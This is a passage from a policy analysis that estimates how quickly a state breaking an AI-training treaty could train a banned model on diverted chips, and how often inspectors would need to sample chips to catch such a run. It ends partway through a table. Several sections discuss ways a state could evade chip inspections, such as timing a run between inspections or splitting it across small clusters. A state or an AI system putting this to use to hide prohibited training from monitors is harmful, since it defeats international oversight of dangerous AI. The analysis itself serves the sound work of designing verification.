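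MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final runs from the FLOP of each released model, with assumed chip prices and utilisation, so the final runs' shares of spending are rough. Their shares of the FLOP are probably higher, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

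Morrison and colleagues measured chip use directly for Olmo 3 and found that experiments and failed runs took 6.85 million of the project's 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82%. That work would have kept the 1,024 chips busy for about nine months, but the 56-day calendar includes almost none of it. The team developed its training recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to the larger model.

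OpenAI spent ten times the compute of its main run, but it was looking for methods that nobody had tried and working on several products at once. A state that wants one model with known abilities doesn't necessarily need that much, because it can copy the methods that worked and skip the ones that didn't. Denain and Wu write that a follower can learn these methods by reading publications, hearing rumours, training on the output of leading models, and studying how those models behave. Knowing that something is possible also saves effort.

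If copying saves much, followers should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. MiniMax's lead also depends heavily on its video models, whose training compute is uncertain. Without them its share would be about 12%, which is an underestimate because the total still includes the video experiments. Three companies are too few to settle the matter. A better reason to expect savings is that most experiments are run to answer questions a copier no longer has.

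The Olmo team published its data, code and intermediate models, so anyone could repeat the project without the nine months of experiments. This would be of little use, because the team also published the finished weights. To copy a model whose weights are secret, the state must reconstruct part of the training recipe, which will require some experiments.

Those experiments fit under the draft treaty's thresholds only if the planned run is modest in size. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not be monitored. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, that allows rehearsals at 1% of full size, which are probably a good guide. For a run the size of Grok 4, the largest unmonitored rehearsal would be one fifty-thousandth of the full run. Even a rehearsal at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would need approval and monitoring, would be only one five-hundredth. If the full run went beyond the frontier, no published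 results could show whether the method still worked at that size. The state would have to find out with larger tests on the diverted chips, which would add to the time between diverting them and finishing the run.

### Why reinforcement learning has its own minimum length

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a batch of tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the weights are updated to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch. If each update has to wait for the whole batch, the stage can't be shorter than the number of updates multiplied by the time the slowest task takes. With 1,000 updates and four-hour tasks, that is 4,000 hours, or about 167 days. More chips let the model attempt more tasks at once, but they don't make a four-hour task finish sooner.

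Even on short tasks, a few long answers can slow training. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), 300 updates to a small Cantonese reasoning model took 76 hours. The model's answers averaged 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384, and waiting for these took up most of the time. Generating answers accounted for 87% of the time in a typical update. Other estimates of that share are 50–80% in *DORA* (2026) and more than 90% in *APRIL* (2025). *Laminar* (2025) points out that adding chips doesn't solve the problem, because most of them finish their share and then wait.

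Adding chips shortens each reinforcement learning update until each chip has only one answer to write. Machine Learning at Scale's *Your RL Training Loop Is a Distributed Systems Problem* gives the example of an update with 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each. One H100 would need about 3.7 hours to write them all, and eight would need 28 minutes. If a chip writes a single answer at an assumed 100 tokens a second, each update takes more than five minutes however many chips are available, and 1,000 updates take nearly four days. This minimum is short for tasks that consist only of reasoning, but much longer when the model spends hours writing code, running it and waiting for the results.

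The figure of 1,000 updates is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports runs of 10,000 updates, which would take four and a half years at four hours each. But those runs went through about 1,000 problems some 30 times, so each update used only about three problems. A state with plenty of chips would use far more problems per update and so need fewer updates, though with diminishing returns, as in pretraining.

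Developers can lower the minimum by choosing shorter tasks or by making the model write faster, such as by giving each chip fewer answers to work on at a time. Faster writing doesn't shorten the time a task spends running code. Developers save the most time by letting the model keep attempting new tasks while the chips update the weights. Each update then uses whatever attempts have finished, and some of those come from a version of the model that is several updates old. If developers allow attempts to be at most five updates old, a four-hour task has to finish within five updates, so updates can't come faster than every 48 minutes.

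| 1,000 updates | Shortest possible stage |
|---|---|
| Four-hour tasks, each update waits for all of them | 167 days |
| The same, with writing twice as fast and half of each task spent running code | 125 days |
| One-hour tasks, each update waits | 42 days |
| Four-hour tasks, attempts up to five updates old | 33 days |
| One-hour tasks, attempts up to five updates old | 8 days |

The limit of five updates comes from *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), which found no loss of quality at that setting. But in its system, each update waited for 95% of the batch, and only the slowest 5% of tasks arrived late. Letting every attempt lag by five updates, as in the table, is riskier. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that old attempts can pull training off course, so developers often have to correct for their age.

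Some systems avoid the lag by starting more tasks than they need and dropping the slow ones. *DORA* argues that this discards the most useful data, because the longest attempts carry the most information. Other systems pause a long attempt at each update and let the new model continue it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise in which training ignores only the parts of an attempt that are too old. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, a survey on a personal blog, says developers of leading open models report that overlapping makes training two to three times as fast. It adds that limits on the age of attempts reduce this speedup most for long tasks, where it is needed.

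### What developers have disclosed about this stage

Frontier developers have published little about their reinforcement learning, and none appears to have said how long it took for a 2026 model. In 2025, The Decoder reported that the reasoning stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 140,000 H100-hours, or six days on 1,000 chips. It put typical reasoning stages at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for Grok 3. The share has probably risen a lot since then, and *Laminar* notes that xAI has run a reinforcement-learning job on 200,000 chips.

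At 10% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need about 116 days for 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Utilisation is lower than in pretraining because generating text uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

The clearest figures again come from Olmo. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. This extra training used about a tenth of the chip-hours of pretraining but took nearly half as many days. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips updating the weights sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for the model's answers, even though the team already overlapped generating answers with updating weights. According to AI Engineer, a speaker from the start-up Applied Compute described large reinforcement-learning runs at the frontier as lasting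 weeks. That fits the Olmo figures, but it is only a remark in a talk.

### Tuning and testing

A state can rehearse post-training on small models, but not everything it learns will apply to a larger one. Ettinger and colleagues had to repeat each stage with several settings because nobody can yet predict which will work best for a given model. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* says that GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 show how much post-training a new pretrained model can need before it performs well, which makes the finishing date hard to predict. A copier has less of an advantage in post-training because, even if it uses existing methods, its pretrained model is new.

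A state that wants one capability can skip most of the testing that companies do before a release, but it still has to check that the model has that capability. More chips let it run tests in parallel, but they don't shorten a test that takes the model a day, and people still have to read the results.

### Failed starts

Some runs fail and have to start again. The best-known record of such failures is the logbook Meta's engineers kept for OPT, a language model from 2022. Sevilla and colleagues cite it as evidence that the engineers couldn't train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines, because they had to find and fix so many failures by hand. Software has improved since then, and most recoveries during Llama's training were automatic.

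Automatic recovery doesn't help when the method is wrong, as in Arcee's unstable first runs of Trinity Large. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, failed attempts raised the compute used for the main reinforcement-learning stage by 46%, from 1,697 chip-hours to 2,472.

Developers also pause or delay training for safety or security. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August 2026. Anthropic delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A state might accept risks that a company wouldn't, but it would have its own reason to be careful with a secret run, because a model that got onto the internet could reveal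 the run. Precautions also use compute. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

A planner can allow for failed starts with a simple formula. If each start fails with probability p and a failure wastes d days on average, then

expected delay = d × p ÷ (1 − p)

If one start in three fails and each failure wastes ten days, the expected delay is five days. A planner who wants to be fairly sure of finishing on time should allow 20 days, enough for two failures, because the chance of three in a row is only 1 in 27. The main benefit of rehearsing on small models and testing the software on a few machines first is that it catches mistakes early, which reduces the time lost per failure.

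Inspectors should not add this delay to their estimate of how soon a state could finish, because in the example two out of three states would succeed on the first attempt and lose no time.

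## Estimating how soon a state with diverted chips could finish

To estimate the time to completion, a planner picks the size of the prohibited run, the number of chips the state can divert and the share of their speed it can use. Dividing the size of the run by the chips' combined usable speed gives the length of the main run. The planner then rejects any result shorter than the work could possibly take, and adds time for preparation and post-training.

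Most of the estimate below uses two sizes of run, 10^26 and 5×10^26 FLOP. The first is between two and three times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The second is the size of Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate. Companies have already reached or passed both sizes, so a state could be fairly sure of what it would get, but neither is a known threshold for danger.

### How many chips a state could divert

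The best evidence on hidden chips comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but buyers there have kept getting them through front companies and brokers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of the AI compute in China.

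The analysts began with indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate channels. These add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, about nine tenths of it from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed appears to have imported about 50,000 more chips than its data centres hold. The analysts scaled the total down for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. A second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and the volume each might sell, gave 700,000.

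The two routes agree fairly well, but some of the same smugglers and news reports appear in both, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. The first route also depends heavily on a guess that investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling. The analysts based that figure partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and they allow a range of 10% to 80%. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e. About half of the gap between that estimate and Epoch AI's comes from Epoch AI's assumption that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer models, and the rest comes from its higher count of chips.

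The figure of 660,000 H100e is generous for a covert run today. Private buyers hold these chips, often in small lots (one dealer spoke of orders for 200 or 300 at a time), so a government would have to seize and gather them first. Some of the chips are also no longer secret, because newspapers have reported the largest diversion cases.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China each move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that the other's auditors can inspect, and delay AI far smarter than humans until 2040. The group estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at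 the start of 2029, so this range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In the version where China cheats, its hidden project has about 500,000.

These shares are lower than the 3% for smuggling because they count only chips that would stay hidden through a determined search by people with the chipmakers' customer records. The stock at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100e, so the shares imply 22,000 to 310,000 hidden H100e. A hundred thousand is therefore a reasonable middle case for a deal signed when the stock is that size. The 660,000 case fits a later deal better, when there will be more chips to hide.

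### Dividing the compute by the chips

At 40% utilisation, a hundred thousand H100e do 4×10^19 FLOP per second, so 10^26 FLOP takes them 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table repeats this calculation for other stocks and training run sizes. Its top row is the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Its bottom row is 4×10^28 FLOP, which a commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives as the compute behind the most advanced system in *AI 2027*, an earlier fictional scenario by the same forecasters.

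| Size of run (FLOP) | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours (too short) | 1 hour (too short) |
| 10^26 | 289 days | 29 days | 4 days (too short) |
| 5×10^26 | 1,450 days | 145 days | 22 days |
| 4×10^28 | 320 years | 32 years | 5 years |

The estimates in the right-hand column could change a good deal because the number of smuggled chips is uncertain. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take 50 days on 290,000 H100e and nine days on 1.6 million.

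Meta achieved 40% utilisation on Llama, with one kind of chip in a purpose-built cluster. A state using seized or smuggled chips would have several generations of them, and when all the chips in a run work in lockstep, the slow ones hold back the fast ones unless engineers divide the work unevenly. At 20% utilisation, every training time in the table would double. Scher and colleagues instead assume that newer chips reach 50% of their 8-bit speed, which would shorten 145 days to 58 and 22 days to nine.

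Reinforcement learning also lowers average utilisation. If a fifth of the 5×10^26 FLOP went into it at 10% utilisation, the whole computation would take 1.6 times as long as the table shows.

### Cells that nobody should believe

The models in the top row are too small to use so many chips. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for network limits, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can keep only about 70,000 H100s busy with batches of 16 million tokens, the size Meta used. Training it would therefore take at least around ten hours.

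For 10^26 FLOP, the same formula gives a limit of about 700,000 H100s, so the four-day cell is only just within it. But the chips would have to finish each update in about a third of a second, compared with six seconds for Meta's, and nobody has published a run like that. If the chips were split among several distant sites, communication could lengthen each update by as much as two thirds, based on the 0.22 seconds Epoch AI calculated for an exchange across the eastern United States.

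Breakdowns rule out the cell. By Epoch AI's count, the smuggled 660,000 H100e amount to about 466,000 physical chips, since the newer models are worth more than one H100 each. At the failure rate Meta saw with Llama, one of them would fail every six and a half minutes. With the ten-minute restarts Meta's engineers reported for 100,000 chips, the run would make almost no progress. Their newer recovery method cut the stall to three minutes. With it, a run of 10^26 FLOP would lose about two days to restarts and one of 5×10^26 about ten, regardless of the number of chips. This raises the four-day estimate to at least six days and the 22-day estimate to 32. Even these estimates assume that a method Meta tested on 98,000 chips works on nearly five times as many.

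The 22-day estimate still holds for pretraining, but a finished model would take longer because reinforcement learning adds its own minimum time. For a thousand updates, that minimum ranges from about 8 to 167 days, depending on how long the tasks are and whether attempts overlap with updates.

### Adding preparation and post-training

There is little evidence on either stage, so the next table gives a fast case and a slow one. In the fast case, a state has rehearsed everything it can and spends two weeks moving its chips and getting a large job to run on them. Post-training then takes nine days, as it did for the Olmo team. In the slow case, preparation takes two months and post-training takes 42 days, the minimum for a thousand updates if each must wait for one-hour tasks to finish. The two weeks and the two months are judgements, based on little more than reports that engineers can need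 weeks to get established software running in a new place.

The last row describes an open breakout by a country with two million H100e, roughly China's total at the end of 2025. Its chips are already installed and working, so preparation takes three days to two weeks.

| Chips | Main run with restarts, 10^26 | Time to completion, 10^26 | Main run with restarts, 5×10^26 | Time to completion, 5×10^26 |
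|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, covert | 291 days | 315–395 days | 4 years | about 4 years |
| 100,000 H100e, covert | 31 days | 55–135 days | 155 days | 180–255 days |
| 660,000 H100e, covert | 6 days | 30–110 days | 32 days | 55–135 days |
| 2 million H100e, open | 6 days | 20–60 days | 19 days | 30–75 days |

A state could take longer than the slow case. If it wants an agent able to work alone for hours, it could spend months more on reinforcement learning, and with only 10,000 chips it might lack the compute to do that stage quickly. Neither case includes failed starts.

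In the bottom two rows, the main run is often the shorter part of the wait. Going from 660,000 covert chips to two million open ones saves the time the state would have spent moving and hiding chips, but it doesn't shorten the smaller run, because a model of that size can't use the extra chips.

### Covert diversion and open breakout

A state that cheats in secret has few chips, so its training run takes a long time, and it has to hide the run throughout. In an open breakout, everyone can see what the state is doing from the first day, and the outcome depends on whether other governments can respond within a few weeks.

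Very large chip stocks do surprisingly little to speed up an open breakout. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures scenario gives the United States 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China 8%. On the 2025 stock, the American share is nearly 18 million H100e, but a training run the size of Grok 4 can use only about 1.6 million H100s at once. The American run would therefore take almost as long as the Chinese one, rather than the 20 hours or so it would take if it could use the whole American stock.

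The extra chips would go into a bigger model rather than a shorter run. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated that a national project in the United States could put training compute two years ahead of its trend. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year, so that project's run would be about 25 times as large as one on trend.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who worked on the scenario, reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a cheater's hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems build their successors faster and faster. That may look hard to square with the totals above, since the scenario's 500,000 H100e would perform 5×10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

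The estimates of a month and a decade can both be right, because the month is the time to repeat what a company has already done, while the decade includes research into what nobody has done, which takes compute for many experiments. In a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who appears to belong to the project's team writes that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. The team estimates a roughly 10% chance that such a project would reach AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself collapses or badly weakens by then.

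So by the team's own estimates, the deal is about five times as likely to break down as a secret project is to succeed. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, focuses his objection here.

### Chips that a deal leaves in place

Plan A holds back software progress from about 2030 but lets the world keep building data centres. By Davidson's reading of the project's figures, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapses, every government and company can use its permitted chips for prohibited work. The project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

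A LessWrong reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however much compute there is, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result. The limits on shortening a training run support this objection. A hundred times as many chips would not cut a month-long run to seven hours, and an intelligence explosion that requires training even one large new model cannot finish in a day. But Davidson's worry remains, because an explosion that lasts a month instead of a year would still leave governments very little time. He also fears that several projects at once could set one off.

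Better algorithms would let a state do more with its diverted chips. Under Plan A, companies must publish the new algorithms they find, and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. A state that left the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. Algorithmic research has recently cut the compute needed to train a given model to about a third each year. If three years of research at that pace had gone unused, the state would need one twenty-seventh of the compute for the same model from the day it left.

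The project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working without a regular coded message from the other. A state that cheated would lose its computers before it could finish.

Davidson doubts that this would work in practice. Even if inspectors noticed a breach within a few days, the intelligence explosion could already be over, and they would be up against a government trying to fool them. The cheating state could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism beforehand or prepared to defend its sites. Davidson worries most that the victim might well decide not to strike. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from firing nuclear weapons would here stop the victim from carrying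 out the punishment, since it would lose its own data centres, chip factories and much of its economy in return.

Davidson would rather freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Forethought concedes that software, unlike chips, leaks to covert projects. Keeping the world's chip stock small slows open breakout, but a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e gets more dangerous every year if algorithms keep improving. Plan A's rule has the opposite effects. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he leans towards freezing chips mainly because governments could reverse that choice more easily.

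By these estimates, the gain from freezing is smaller than it sounds for a run the size of Grok 4, because two million H100e already bring the wait close to its minimum. Freezing matters much more for larger runs. The fictional 4×10^28 FLOP run would take 1.6 years on two million H100e and under a week on 200 million, if training time kept falling in proportion to the number of chips.

### How MIRI's limits lengthen the clock

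The length of a training run is its total compute divided by the cluster's computing speed. MIRI's draft treaty would limit both, capping runs at 10^24 FLOP and unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents.

Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform 6.4×10^15 FLOP per second. Under Scher and colleagues' assumption, they perform 1.6×10^16, which makes the limit look less strict.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 16 H100s at 40% of 16-bit speed | 16 H100s at 50% of 8-bit speed |
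|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 10^26 | 500 years | 200 years |
| 5×10^26 | 2,500 years | 1,000 years |

Memory is also an obstacle. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, hold about 1.3 terabytes, while one copy of Llama 3.1 405B saved during training took up 4.9 terabytes.

A state could set up many illegal clusters, each within the size limit, and link them over the internet. Matching the 10,000 H100e in the first column would take 625 clusters. Each would look innocent, but Epoch AI's figures on internet training imply that a run across that many sites would need about three and a half times the compute, which stretches the 289 days for 10^26 FLOP to nearly three years. This is a long extrapolation from experiments with eight sites, and it ignores the memory problem. The state could instead put all the chips at one site and finish in 289 days, but a site that large would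 be easier to find.

The cap on training runs determines how much of the work a state can do legally before it switches to diverted chips. Suppose the dangerous level were 5×10^26 FLOP and the treaty allowed runs of up to 2.5×10^26. A state with 100,000 hidden H100e could continue training a legal model and finish in 72 days instead of 145, provided the legal model was big enough to benefit from the extra training. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, starting from a legal model would save 0.2% of the run, or a few hours. Even starting from one of the open models that anyone can already download, trained with about 5×10^24 FLOP, would save only 1%.

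Neither limit does much about open breakout. The treaty lets existing chips keep running permitted AI models in monitored data centres, and a government that expelled the inspectors could use all the chips in its centres as it liked. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave other countries little time to react. They write that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them. They chose the milder rule because they thought governments were more likely to accept it, and because it keeps today's AI in use. They rely on quick detection and a willingness to enforce the treaty.

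### Threefold progress, and the missing danger level

These run lengths are for today's methods. If algorithmic progress continues at threefold a year, they would all shrink threefold a year. The next table shows how long the state would need to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 or 5×10^26 FLOP today.

| Performance to match | Chips | Today | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
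| 10^26 | 10,000 H100e | 289 days | 96 days | 11 days |
| 10^26 | 100,000 H100e | 29 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| 10^26 | 660,000 H100e | 4 days | 35 hours | 4 hours |
| 5×10^26 | 10,000 H100e | 1,450 days | 480 days | 54 days |
| 5×10^26 | 100,000 H100e | 145 days | 48 days | 5 days |
| 5×10^26 | 660,000 H100e | 22 days | 7 days | 19 hours |

The shortest entries are again too short to be possible. Part of the minimum time also shrinks, because a model that needs less compute usually needs fewer updates, but the length of a reinforcement-learning task does not depend on the efficiency of pretraining. In the fast case, preparation and post-training still take 23 days even when the run itself takes almost no time. Algorithmic progress therefore saves weeks for the best-supplied states and years for a state with 10,000 chips. After three years of progress, that state could finish about as soon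 as one with 270,000 chips could today.

A state with few chips might finish sooner by waiting before it starts training. If it had 10,000 H100e and training efficiency tripled each year, it would match Grok 4 soonest by waiting 16 months and then training for 11. That would take 27 months in total, compared with four years if it started immediately.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. They estimate that the compute needed for training falls threefold each year, and the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls with it. A limit of 16 H100e would have to drop to about five after a year and to less than one chip after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress also comes in jumps, with little warning. They cite an estimate that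 the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, close to two years of average progress.

People disagree about how likely another such jump is. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that free publication will probably lead someone to an algorithm that makes a superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find such an algorithm. The project's side also argues that leaps at low compute have been rare despite a long search for them. That is a fair reason to think a leap unlikely in any one year, but a weaker one over the decade or more that these agreements would have to last.

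The biggest uncertainty is how much training compute the state would need, and so which row of the tables applies. "Nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels," Scher and colleagues write. With 100,000 H100e, the main run would take under a day at 10^24 FLOP and 32 years at 4×10^28 FLOP. By comparison, estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary by a factor of about five and a half, and plausible utilisation varies by a factor of about five.

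Further measurement won't easily narrow this estimate, because FLOP are only a stand-in for what a model can do. A run of 10^24 FLOP produces a much better model now than it did three years ago. Post-training can add abilities at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, and a finished model can do harder things if given more computing time to reason before answering. The amount of training needed for a dangerous model also depends on what the state wants to use it for. A model that helps design a weapon may need far less training than one that can take over AI research.

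Each time developers train and test a larger model, they learn about the risks up to that size but not beyond it. This gives them a lower bound on how much training compute is dangerous. The bound rises as they train larger models but falls as algorithms improve, because a 10^26 FLOP run that was safe with last year's methods may not be safe with this year's. Scher and colleagues therefore set the cap well below the largest existing runs, since they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. A government that doubts the danger will see the same uncertainty as a reason to set the cap higher, and each tenfold increase lets a state do ten times as much of the work before it breaks any rule.

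## How often inspectors would have to look

The inspection interval is the time between checks of the same chips. It has to be short enough that inspectors find a banned run while governments can still stop it. Nuclear inspectors have used such intervals for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons, and it bases its deadlines on how long that would take.

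### Deadlines for plutonium

The agency starts from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material it holds into the metal parts of a bomb. Its *Safeguards Glossary* estimates this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, and 1 to 3 weeks for their compounds. Material in spent reactor fuel would take 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. These estimates exclude transport and final assembly, and assume that the state has already built its plants, tested the process on dummy parts and finished the rest of the bomb.

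In the glossary's 2001 edition, the agency says the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. It sets goals of one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The match is loose in the most important case, because a state holding plutonium metal could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline.

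The 2022 edition keeps the conversion times, but the IAEA now defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on the way to a bomb, for example from the diversion to the end of the path. This is close to time to completion for a training run.

### What chips change

The IAEA assumes that a violator is well prepared, and AI inspectors should likewise assume that a state has prepared its software and data and finished its rehearsals before it touches any monitored chips. If they followed the IAEA strictly, they would also not count the weeks the state needs to move its chips.

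The deadlines themselves can't be applied to AI training. Conversion time depends mainly on the form of the material, so one table works for every country, but the length of a training run depends on how many chips the state uses. The 29-day run estimated above for 100,000 H100s would take ten times as long on 10,000, so a fixed deadline for "AI chips" would be too long for a large stock or needlessly short for a small one.

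Chips are also reusable. If a state has put eight kilograms of plutonium into a bomb, the material is still missing at the next stocktaking, but chips can finish a banned run and be back at permitted work, all accounted for, when the inspectors arrive. Inspectors therefore need a record of what the chips did between visits as well as a count of them.

### Shavit's sampling formula

Shavit proposes that the chips keep this record. A chip's built-in software would pause the chip at random moments, copy the piece of the model's weights in its memory and store a hash, a short fingerprint of that copy. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the owner for the matching weights and training records. They could check the records by repeating parts of the training on a neutral cluster. One hash from a banned run would be enough to expose it, and an owner who couldn't explain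 a hash would have broken the rules.

The number of chips to inspect at each check is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

The table explains the symbols and gives values for a state with a million H100s that carries out 1.27×10^26 FLOP of banned training in either a month or a week.

| Symbol | Meaning | Month-long run | Week-long run |
|---|---|---|---|
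| H | Size of the banned training, in FLOP | 1.27×10^26 | 1.27×10^26 |
| a | FLOP one chip can do in a day at peak speed | 8.64×10^19 | 8.64×10^19 |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 | 7 |
| Tm | Inspection interval, in days | 30 | 7 |
| C | Chips the state owns | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| p | Desired chance of detection | 90% | 90% |
| s | Chips to inspect at each check | about 48 | about 21 |

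H ÷ a is the work in chip-days, here 1.47 million. Doing that work in 30 days takes 49,000 chips, or 4.9% of the stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one by the end of the 30 days. Each inspected chip then has a 4.7% chance of exposing the run. If inspectors check 48 chips, the chance that all of them miss is about 10%. Repeated every 30 days, this comes to about 590 inspections a year. The last factor in the formula, Tm ÷ T, spreads the inspections over several checks when a run lasts longer than one interval.

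The week-long run needs 210,000 chips, but only half of them will have taken a snapshot. Each inspected chip then has a 10.6% chance of exposing the run, so inspecting 21 is enough. Because inspectors have to come every week, they check about 1,075 chips a year.

These figures use an inspection interval equal to the length of the run. Shavit's table, which assumes 30 days, gives higher numbers. For 1.27×10^26 FLOP it lists 6,020 inspections a year with ten million chips and 60 with 100,000, while the formula gives about 6,000 and 45. Replacing log(1 − x) with −x reproduces the table's numbers exactly, but this approximation works well only when each inspection has a small chance of success.

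Shavit assumes that chips run at their peak speed, which overstates the number of inspections needed to catch a real run. At 40% utilisation, the month-long run would occupy 122,000 chips, and 19 inspections would be enough. The number also depends on the desired chance of detection. Shavit uses 90%, which the IAEA classed as "high" in its 2001 glossary, where 20% is "low". At peak speed, inspecting five chips a month would give a 20% chance.

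In the formula, H is also the legal limit. Only snapshots taken after a run passes that limit are evidence of a violation, because a run caught earlier might have stopped in time. The figure of 48 chips therefore applies to a run that passes a limit of 1.27×10^26 FLOP and continues to twice that amount. If the limit were half as high and the state stopped at 1.27×10^26 FLOP, only snapshots from the second half of the run would be incriminating. Inspectors would then need to check 59 chips a month for the 30-day run and 36 a week for the 7-day run.

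Several owners could evade this by each lending a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit suggests that an international inspectorate treat all the world's chips as one stock. For the 22 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, checking monthly for a 1.27×10^26 run would take about 13,000 inspections a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 a year, so 13 inspectors would be enough. At the 10^24 limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, the same calculation gives about 1,700 inspectors, six times the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

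### Short runs are easier to find and harder to stop

A state can't escape this kind of sampling by changing the length of its run. Shavit proves that splitting the same work among more chips never lowers the chance of detection, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and more chips hold at least one. Using fewer chips for up to a hundred times as long lowers the chance by less than 5%, because inspectors get more rounds in which to find the smaller cluster.

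If the state with a million chips used 4,000 of them for a year instead of 49,000 for a month, inspectors checking 48 chips a month would still have an 89% chance of finding the run by the end. Random sampling therefore removes most of the advantage a small, slow cluster has against inspectors who only count chips.

Six months into the year-long run, inspectors would have about a two in three chance of having already found it. If the state instead trained for one week on 210,000 chips, the same monthly check of 48 chips would have a more than 99% chance of finding the run, provided it took place during that week. But a state that knew the schedule could start the day after an inspection and finish the model 23 days before the next one. Even if inspectors came at unpredictable times, about once a month, they would probably arrive after the run had ended.

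Inspectors who discover a nuclear violation late may still have a physical weapon to find and dismantle, but by the time they prove that a training run took place, the state may already have copied the model's weights. Mark Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, argues that finding a run after the state has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He proposes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that chips report on their use during training, with a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

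### Catching a run before it ends

Shavit's remedy is to set the detection threshold at a fraction of the banned size and to inspect a few chips at a time on a rolling basis. A run then starts to leave suspicious snapshots well before it is finished. The next table applies this to the two runs above, taken as 1.27×10^26 FLOP in total, with the threshold at a quarter of that. It shows how many inspections are needed each year for a 90% chance of detection, and the daily figures are approximate.

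| Run | One check, just after it ends | Daily checks, found by the end | Daily checks, found by halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
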